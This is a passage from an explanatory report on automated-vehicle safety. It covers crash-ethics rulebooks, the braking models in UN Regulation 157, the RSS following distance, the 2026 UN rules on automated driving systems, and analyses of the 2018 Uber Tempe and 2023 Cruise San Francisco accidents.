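| Brake in lane | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Brake and steer | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0 |

If a rulebook ranks low average risk first and equality second, the car brakes in its lane, because an average risk of 0.05 is lower than one of 0.055. Equality doesn't affect the choice, since it would only be used to break a tie in average risk.

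A planner that gives both principles a weight of 1 adds the last two columns. Braking in lane scores 0.15 and steering scores 0.055, so the car steers. The worst possible harm is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice. I have left responsibility out of this calculation.

 

The planner would brake in lane only if average risk had more than 20 times the weight of equality. The rulebook ranks average risk above equality, which in effect makes that ratio infinite, so the car brakes. If the two rules were reversed, the car would steer. A regulator who required rulebooks would therefore also have to prescribe the order of the rules to determine what the car does in this case.

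Equal weights can also make the planner endanger the occupant without helping the cyclist. Suppose the only alternative to braking in lane were a path that left the cyclist's risk at 0.10 and raised the occupant's to 0.10 as well. The planner would choose that path because it would score 0.10, better than the 0.15 for braking in lane. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In this example, the planner avoids the problem if equality has less than half the weight of average risk.

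Both the rulebook and the planner appear to satisfy the German clause on unavoidable crashes, since they give priority to protecting people and use no personal characteristics. But they differ in how they treat the cyclist.

### Breaking a traffic rule to avoid a crash

A car can sometimes avoid a crash by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle. The rulebook of Censi and colleagues ranks avoiding a collision above respecting the line, so the car crosses if the other lane is clear.

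Under German law, a driverless vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, possibly far away, who decides whether to allow it. The German government gives the example of a traffic light stuck on red. This procedure is too slow for a vehicle that is a second away from a collision. According to the law's explanatory notes, the vehicle must deal with such brief problems by itself. The law requires it both to obey traffic rules and to avoid harm, but does not explicitly rank the two.

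D'Amato and colleagues propose a way to rank them in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They start from the duty of care that road users owe one another. An automated vehicle should normally follow the traffic code. If someone else's behaviour creates a danger, it may break the code to avoid a collision, as long as it does not breach its duty of care to anyone else. A car could therefore cross a solid line to avoid a child who runs into the road, but not if that meant hitting an oncoming motorcyclist. In that case, it would have to stay in its lane and brake as hard as it could.

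This principle gives engineers a condition they can test without comparing the value of two lives. But it protects the motorcyclist because the motorcyclist has done nothing wrong, and a small child who runs after a ball isn't to blame either.

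## Braking limits for automated cars in UN Regulation 157 and the RSS model

German law requires a driverless car to avoid harm but gives no figure for how quickly it must brake. UN Regulation 157 gives such figures by describing a careful human driver, and a car that drives itself on a motorway must avoid the crashes that this driver would have avoided. Engineers have also derived a safe following distance from physics in a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In June 2026 a UN forum voted for a broader regulation that leaves most such numbers to manufacturers, who must justify them.

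### A careful driver in numbers

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The person in the driver's seat can do other things but must take over when the system signals. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes the regulation as the first for a system that fully takes over the driving for part of a trip.

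UN Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to *UN R157* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The braking figures are in the 2023 version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). GlobalAutoRegs lists four supplements adopted by June 2025, which deal with other matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference.

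Under the regulation, the system must not cause a collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, engineers can simulate how a competent and careful human driver would have responded. They do this with a reference driver model, a formula for such a driver's response, and an annex to the regulation offers two. In the simpler one, the driver waits until a crash is close and then brakes hard. When another car cuts in, this emergency-braking driver responds in four steps:

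1. A car normally wanders up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Once the other car has moved further than that, the driver starts to assess the risk.
2. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds.
3. If the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds, the driver recognises a danger and needs another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

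At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver's brakes come on. The drafters expected automated systems to avoid some crashes that this driver could not.

The regulation cites no experiment or accident records for these values. It states only that they take account of attentive drivers who have driver-assistance systems, so readers can't tell whether 0.75 seconds is typical of attentive drivers or achieved only by the quickest. At the same closing speed, a driver who needs 1.25 seconds gets another 5 metres closer before braking. The threshold for the F-16's automatic recovery is easier to judge because the researchers described which pilots they tested and how.

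### When the car must avoid a cut-in

For cut-ins, the regulation also reduces the duty to a single condition. The car must avoid the collision if

TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds and v is the closing speed in metres per second. The 6 is a braking rate of 6 m/s². At that rate, a car needs a distance of v²/(2 × 6) to lose its closing speed, and dividing by v turns this distance into a time. The remaining 0.35 seconds presumably allows for the brakes to take effect.

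At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres. At 20 m/s it is about 2.02 seconds and 40 metres, so doubling the closing speed more than triples the gap.

Testers measure the time to collision when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The condition applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. In other cases the system must still try to reduce the risk, but the regulation does not require it to avoid the crash.

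This condition and the emergency-braking driver model do not always set the same limit. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide starts from the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 m/s, with a closing speed of 10 m/s. It travels about 1.1 metres sideways before testers measure the gap. The model driver would then need a gap of about 13.7 metres to avoid a crash, but the condition requires the automated car to avoid one at 11.8 metres, so it has to do better than the driver. If the other car moves sideways at half that speed, the driver has noticed it earlier and needs only about 6.5 metres. Between 6.5 and 11.8 metres, the condition does not require the automated car to avoid a crash that the driver would have avoided, although an approval authority could still apply the general duty. A car that moves sideways faster than about 1.5 m/s covers the 1.1 metres in less than 0.72 seconds,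 so the condition doesn't apply to it.

### A driver who brakes early

The regulation's other reference driver follows the fuzzy safety model, for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published software. "Fuzzy" means that the model rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of as present or absent. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the model's approach as defensive driving, in which the car brakes early and comfortably to avoid harsher action later.

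The model first checks whether the two cars are on course to meet. The other car has to be ahead, slower and moving towards the automated car's path, and it has to get there before the automated car has passed. If any of these conditions fails, the model driver does not brake. Otherwise, the model calculates two distances:

safe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

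Here v is the automated car's speed and u is the other car's. The reaction time is again 0.75 seconds. The model treats 4 m/s² as comfortable braking and 6 m/s² as the automated car's maximum, and assumes the other car could brake at 7 m/s². The 2 metres is the gap that should remain when both cars have stopped.

If the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s and the other at 10 m/s, the safe distance is about 60 metres and the unsafe distance about 41. The model also subtracts the 2 metres from the actual gap, so it counts them twice, as *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. The danger rating therefore rises from 0 at a gap of 62 metres to 1 at 43 metres, and the driver applies that fraction of comfortable braking. A separate calculation for imminent danger raises the braking from 4 to 6 m/s² as the gap shrinks from 20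 metres to about 16.

The table shows how hard each model driver decides to brake at these speeds, once the other car has clearly begun to cut in.

| Gap | Time to collision | Emergency-braking driver | Fuzzy model driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 5 s | No braking | 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 3 s | No braking | 4 m/s² |
| 18 m | 1.8 s | Up to 7.6 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 1.2 s | Up to 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

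Because one model's driver starts braking earlier and the other's brakes harder, a crash can be preventable under one model but not the other. The regulation lets engineers take guidance from either. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* also examined how testers describe each scenario in numbers, such as speeds and distances, and found that the effect of those choices on the result depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the criteria for passing.

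The two models are also not independent evidence about human drivers. Both use the 0.75-second delay, and braking in the fuzzy model builds up at 12.65 m/s³, which equals the other model's 0.774 g spread over 0.6 seconds.

### The following distance in RSS

The fuzzy model's safe distance has almost the same form as the central formula of RSS, which researchers at the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They did not try to model a typical driver. They started from the principle that a car should keep far enough back that it won't hit the car in front, whatever that car does. The minimum distance is

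d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

The formula follows from a worst case:

1. The front car, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. It stops after v_f²/(2b_max).
2. The rear car, travelling at v, takes a time ρ to respond. In that time it may even be accelerating at a, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
3. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min and needs up to (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop.
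4. The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because after their speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a is 3 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. The table shows the effect of changing the response time or the rear car's braking. The last column gives the number of cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the calculated distance.

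| Response time | Rear car's minimum braking | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 s | 1,490 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 63 m | 3.1 s | 1,070 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 s | 2,490 |

The two-second rule that many drivers learn gives a following distance of 40 metres at this speed. Regulation 157 sets minimum following distances up to 60 km/h and leaves higher speeds to national traffic rules. At 60 km/h, its minimum for a car is 26.7 metres, while RSS gives about 33 metres with the values in the first row and 19 metres with those in the last.

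### What RSS proves

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The rear car must then make the "proper response" by braking at b_min or harder once the response time is over, until the distance is safe again. If every driver and machine follows the rules, no collisions occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls this "a driving utopia". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars heading towards each other in one lane. In the second case, both cars have to stop. With the values in the first row of the table, they need 136 metres between them if each is travelling at 20 m/s.

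*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause a crash, although the car may still be involved in one. If a crash happens, the responsibility lies with whoever failed to make the proper response.

The proof depends on assumptions about physics, such as that the front car cannot stop faster than its brakes allow. If that car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once. A car following 43 metres behind needs 68 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so it would hit the wreck at about 50 km/h. It would have to brake much harder than the formula requires to avoid the collision.

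### Objections and replies

An obvious weakness of the proof is that it assumes the sensors' readings are correct. If they measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 18, the calculated distance is almost 5 metres too short. If they miss the car altogether, the formula can't be applied. Mobileye treats perception as a separate problem and builds two sensing systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar (a laser sensor), so that the car misses something only if both fail. If each system failed once in 10,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But heavy rain or an unfamiliar object could cause both systems to fail at once, so the true rate would probably be higher.

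RSS can also make a car too cautious. In dense traffic, other drivers may move into a gap of 43 or 63 metres, and the automated car then has to drop back again. The worst-case assumptions can be adjusted to shorten this gap. A human driver might be pressing the accelerator when the car in front brakes, but a computer can detect whether its car is accelerating. If the car is holding a steady speed and won't accelerate during the response time, a is zero and the safe distance falls from 43 metres to 35. Raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the distance more, but the car must then brake harder in an emergency, which gives the driver behind less time to react and isn't possible on an icy road.

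Other road users may not follow the rules. No rule can protect a car stopped in a traffic jam from someone who drives into the back of it, so a proof may be able to guarantee only that the car will not cause a crash. Designers may, however, concentrate on blame and neglect avoidable crashes that would not be the car's fault. NuTonomy's software did something similar when it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. Regulation 157 addresses this by separately requiring the system to avoid a collision, whoever created the danger, if it can do so safely and without causing another.

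### Who should choose the values

Manufacturers can measure some of these values, such as how quickly their cars respond and how hard they brake on different surfaces. Measurement also helps set the value for how hard the car in front might brake, but somebody has to decide which cars to allow for. Raising b_max from 8 to 10 m/s², to allow for a sports car, adds 5 metres to the distance in the first row of the table. The longer gap makes the road safer for the few drivers in front for whom those 5 metres matter, but reduces the road's capacity for everyone.

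The manufacturer also has a stake in the answer, because RSS assigns blame based on the safe distance. Suppose its car follows 30 metres behind another at 20 m/s. The car is far enough back if b_min is 6 m/s², which gives a safe distance of 24 metres, but much too close if b_min is 4 m/s², which gives 43 metres. A manufacturer that chose its own values would therefore help determine when it is liable.

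A public body could reasonably set the assumptions about other road users, while the manufacturer proves the response time and braking of its own car. The public body would also have to limit how much hard braking a manufacturer can count on, because the drivers behind bear part of that risk. Regulation 157 shows that governments can agree on such numbers, at least for a few manoeuvres on one type of road.

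### A safety case in place of fixed numbers

The driver models in Regulation 157 cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. A driverless taxi in a city encounters far more situations than regulators could write formulas for.

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is a UN regulation, to be numbered 185, that will bind the countries that apply it. The other is a global technical regulation, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a non-binding template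 for a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and take effect on the same day in late January 2027.

Both texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Authorities review the safety case and can ask for further tests. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. It has to monitor its cars in use and report significant safety events.

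Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft template, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. The template's duties are general, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces minutes of a March meeting where a co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

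For cut-ins, a safety case might look like this (the example is invented):

- **Claim:** The car avoids every cut-in crash that a competent and careful driver would avoid.
- **Argument:** The manufacturer has identified the kinds of cut-in that happen where the car operates, and the car does at least as well as a reference driver in each.
- **Evidence:** The manufacturer supplies traffic recordings, simulation results, track tests that show the simulation is accurate, and reports from cars in use.

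This argument still depends on numbers, such as the reference driver's reaction time. The manufacturer now proposes them, and the approval authority decides whether to accept them. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human standard. They could use a reference driver, assess the car's behaviour in some other way, or combine several methods, with no method presumed better. Waymo, for example, already has its own human benchmark. The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the drafters planned to submit a refined version in September.

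The new approach therefore removes most fixed performance numbers from the general regulation, but other laws can still contain them. According to the Council of the European Union, changes to Regulation 157 were on the agenda of the same June session, which suggests that governments intend to keep that regulation. Countries can also add their own numbers. China's representative told the drafters that its national regulation would build on the template with more detailed provisions. In the United States, federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case alone would hardly satisfy that requirement.

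A safety case can cover situations that no regulator has thought of, and it lets a manufacturer use a better driver model once researchers develop one. It also makes the standard harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can work out the 1.18-second limit from the published text of Regulation 157, but even under that regulation manufacturers show some of their safety analysis only to inspectors. If authorities treat safety cases the same way, the public may never learn what reaction time a manufacturer assumed. The authority's engineers would have to notice if the assumed time was too generous or if the manufacturer had left out a common kind of cut-in.

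Manufacturers must also monitor cars in use, which provides a later check. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. If cars on the road keep braking too late for a certain kind of cut-in, the manufacturer must investigate and report the problem, and can then correct both the car and the safety case. But governments have to vote on an amendment to change the 0.35 seconds in Regulation 157.

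## Two self-driving car accidents: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

The new UN rules leave manufacturers to decide how their cars respond in an emergency and to defend that decision. Two American accidents show how those responses can go wrong. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after a rule against false braking delayed its braking by a second. In San Francisco, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) because its software made it pull over. Investigators found no broken sensor or failed computer in either case.

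### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h). An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. These figures come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

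| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | None |
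| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car was already slowing slightly at 1.5 seconds, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The software predicted where an object would go from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was expected to follow that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, Herzberg would have covered nearly 6 metres between the first detection and 1.5 seconds before impact. The sensors recorded her positions over that distance,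 but the software never combined enough of them to determine that she was crossing.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues in 4brad's *New NTSB report is out* that losing these positions mattered more than the wrong labels. He says that all such systems misclassify objects, and that this does little harm if they keep track of where the object has been. The software also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk, which the NTSB lists among the reasons the prediction failed. Templeton replies that this played no part because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

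### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or by changing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. The second figure limits jerk, or how suddenly the brakes come on. For emergencies, Uber had written a procedure that it called action suppression:

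1. For one second, the car does not brake. The software checks whether the danger is real and looks for another path. The operator can take over, but no alert sounds.
2. If the danger remains, the software calculates whether braking within both limits would still prevent the collision.
3. If it would, the car brakes as hard as the limits allow.
4. If it would not, the car sounds an alert and slows down gradually.

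The last step meant that the car braked least in the worst emergencies. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. Templeton explains that prototypes often detect objects that are not there, and that a car that braked for all of them would be unusable. The F-16's ground collision system also waits, but only for as long as a hard pull-up can still save the aircraft. Uber's delay lasted one second no matter how little time was left, and the car might then brake only weakly.

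The recorded speeds suggest the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s², and police tests showed it could average about 9 m/s² on that road. The table gives rough impact speeds for different responses at that moment, assuming the brakes respond instantly to a command.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
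|---|---|
| Action suppression, as happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 35 mph |
| The same, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| Immediate full braking at 9 m/s² | The car stops just short |

Removing the one-second delay would therefore have helped little by itself. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and less time than that remained before the impact.

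### The operator and the disabled brakes

Uber relied mainly on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

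If the alert had sounded at the start of the suppression, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds to respond, which was probably not enough. Drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, according to the engineers who later studied the Cruise accident. The procedure could work only if the operator had already noticed the danger without help. People are poor at this kind of supervision, and the NTSB cites research showing that they get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable. About five months before the accident, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

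The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies set it up this way because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake unit had no way to prioritize competing commands. After the accident, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

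Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the accident on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Slowing the car also gave the simulated pedestrian time to walk clear. Uber had in effect switched off a simple, proven safety monitor while its complex controller was still experimental, the reverse of run-time assurance.

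### What would have caught the Tempe fault

The software worked as its designers intended. It suppressed braking for one second, then sounded the alert and began to slow the car. Verification would have missed the fault because it was in the specification itself.

A track test would probably have revealed the problem. Uber could have moved a dummy with a bicycle across the path of one of its cars travelling at 45 mph, at night and away from a crosswalk. The operator would have had to avoid intervening, because braking in time would have hidden the problem. Recordings might have revealed part of it more cheaply. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Engineers could have replayed those encounters and checked whether the predicted path jumped each time the classification changed.

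Such a test also has to measure how hard the car brakes, because a test of reaction time alone can give a good score to a car that brakes too weakly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes scenario tests in which an automated car reacted within 1.5 seconds in 82 of 102 runs that ended in a collision. The car usually braked at 0.5 m/s² or less, regardless of how hard it needed to brake.

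Uber changed most of the rules after the accident. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber simulated the accident with software from September 2018, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

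Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph. The slower speed therefore leaves much more time to confirm that an object is real before braking. The result doesn't show that Uber could have removed the delay at the speed it was using in Tempe.

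A learned policy might have predicted Herzberg's path better if it had used all her past positions, however the system classified her. But Uber got the same improvement by changing a rule. Training a network would not have removed the problem of false braking, since a network trained with too large a penalty for unnecessary stops could also have learned to hesitate. Investigators could at least find Uber's one-second delay by reading the design.

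### A stop of a twentieth of a second

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the San Francisco accident. A partly redacted version of the analysis appears in Cruise (2024), a regulatory filing, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her without braking, threw her into the taxi's path, and its driver fled. Counting from the moment the taxi hit her:

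- **2.9 seconds before:** The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) before the point of impact.
- **0.25 seconds before:** The taxi's software commands braking and steering, at a speed of 19.1 mph.
- **Impact:** The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel runs over her 0.23 seconds later.
- **1.78 seconds after:** The taxi stops.
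- **1.83 seconds after:** It starts to pull over with the woman underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph.
- **5.8 seconds after:** A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a second stop.
- **8.8 seconds after:** The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet from where it first stopped.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Even a driver who expected trouble would have needed longer than 0.78 seconds to react. A computer could have prevented contact by braking at the moment she landed. Koopman (2024) adds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi's cameras had captured the Nissan hitting her, and that the software should have treated this as a warning. There is a strong case that the car should have responded earlier, but it concerns how well the car could predict an unusual event. Moving off again was a different kind of failure, because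 the car had already stopped.

### Why the taxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or pulled it over out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had made contact, and how severe the collision seemed. The taxi should have stayed still after a frontal collision with the woman.

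The software recorded a side collision instead. It inferred the location of an impact from where its sensors had last tracked nearby objects. By then the woman was so close to the front of the taxi that its lidar detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the taxi, so the software chose the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have kept it still. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software moved the taxi further. If either the software's estimate of the impact location or the map had been correct, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

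The rule treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so losing track of what the woman was did not affect this choice. That was sensibly cautious, but the rule was less cautious about where she was, and the published analysis describes no separate response for a collision whose location was uncertain.

According to Exponent, an alert and attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Such a driver might not have known where the woman was either, but that would have been a reason to stay still. This judgement is easy to write as a decision rule that after hitting what may be a person, the car should not move until it has located that person. Koopman recommends much the same rule and would include checking the space under the car.

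One of the taxi's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the taxi within about five seconds, while it was still pulling over. If the software had waited for them before pulling over, they could have prevented the dragging, provided they recognised what had happened.

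The rule that stopped the taxi was meant for mechanical faults. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, which made one rear wheel turn differently from the others, and the software classified this as a loss of driving ability. Without that stop, the taxi could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to pull over, according to Quinn Emanuel's account of a Cruise meeting.

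### When a minimal risk condition adds risk

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Koopman notes that the industry definition of this condition requires only a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash. It doesn't require that state to be the safest one available, and it leaves out the risk of getting there.

Stopping in the wrong place can also cause harm. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) analysed public records of automated cars that stopped when they were uncertain. Some blocked traffic or got in the way of emergency services. Before the San Francisco accident, city officials had criticised Cruise for such incidents, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led the company to prefer moving its cars out of the way.

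The best place to stop depends on the road. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that on a motorway, stopping in a traffic lane is usually unsafe, and the hard shoulder normally carries the least risk. In a city, other vehicles are slower and drivers are more used to stationary cars, so stopping in the lane is less dangerous. Moving off again can also create risk, because other drivers may expect the car to stay where it is.

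A rough calculation shows that a car should pull over after a collision only if it is very unlikely that somebody is underneath. Suppose that if the car stays in its lane for 30 seconds, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that another vehicle will hit it and seriously injure someone. Suppose also that pulling over always causes serious injury if a person is underneath, and is otherwise safe. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. The chance may well be that low after an ordinary bump with another car, but it is almost certainly much higher after the car hits an object that its software already treats as a possible pedestrian. Even if the danger from traffic were 100 times greater, the car should stay put unless the chance were below 1 in 100.

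### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. The company had spent about three weeks looking for similar cases in past driving data and simulations. It found that the software could respond wrongly after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. According to the recall filing, the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October with the updated software. The filing does not give the new conditions for pulling over, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise improved how the software locates an impact, made the car stay still more often, or did both.

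Cruise had also failed to explain the dragging clearly to regulators and the press, and California suspended its driverless permit. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was separately investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians before any collision, which the recall did not address. A later Cruise recall, described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, concerned the opposite kind of error, unexpected braking, which could lead a vehicle following closely to hit the car from behind.

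### What would have caught the Cruise fault

Verification might have caught part of this fault. Checking the map against the street should have found the wrong lane label. If the specification required the software to locate every impact correctly, a test with a dummy low in front of the bumper could have shown that it did not. But checking that the software pulled over after a side collision would have found no fault, because pulling over was what it was supposed to do. Exponent found no software fault, but the recall filing describes a defect. Koopman reconciles the two by arguing that software can work as written and still be inadequate for the situations it encounters, which safety engineers call a functional insufficiency.

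The missing test was a track test of the whole sequence, in which the car hits a soft dummy lying in the road and testers check whether the car then stays still. In some runs, they could position the dummy so that it was partly hidden from the lidar. In simulation, engineers could also give the software a false impact location or a wrong map label and check whether the car still stayed put. This would show how well the rule tolerates errors that designers know will occur, even if they cannot predict which ones.

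According to Koopman, Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an accident as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Few test designers would have thought of a person thrown from one car into the path of another. But someone who has fallen in the road can end up in the same position under the bumper, so a test that started from that position would have covered both cases.

### Whether a learned policy would have stayed still

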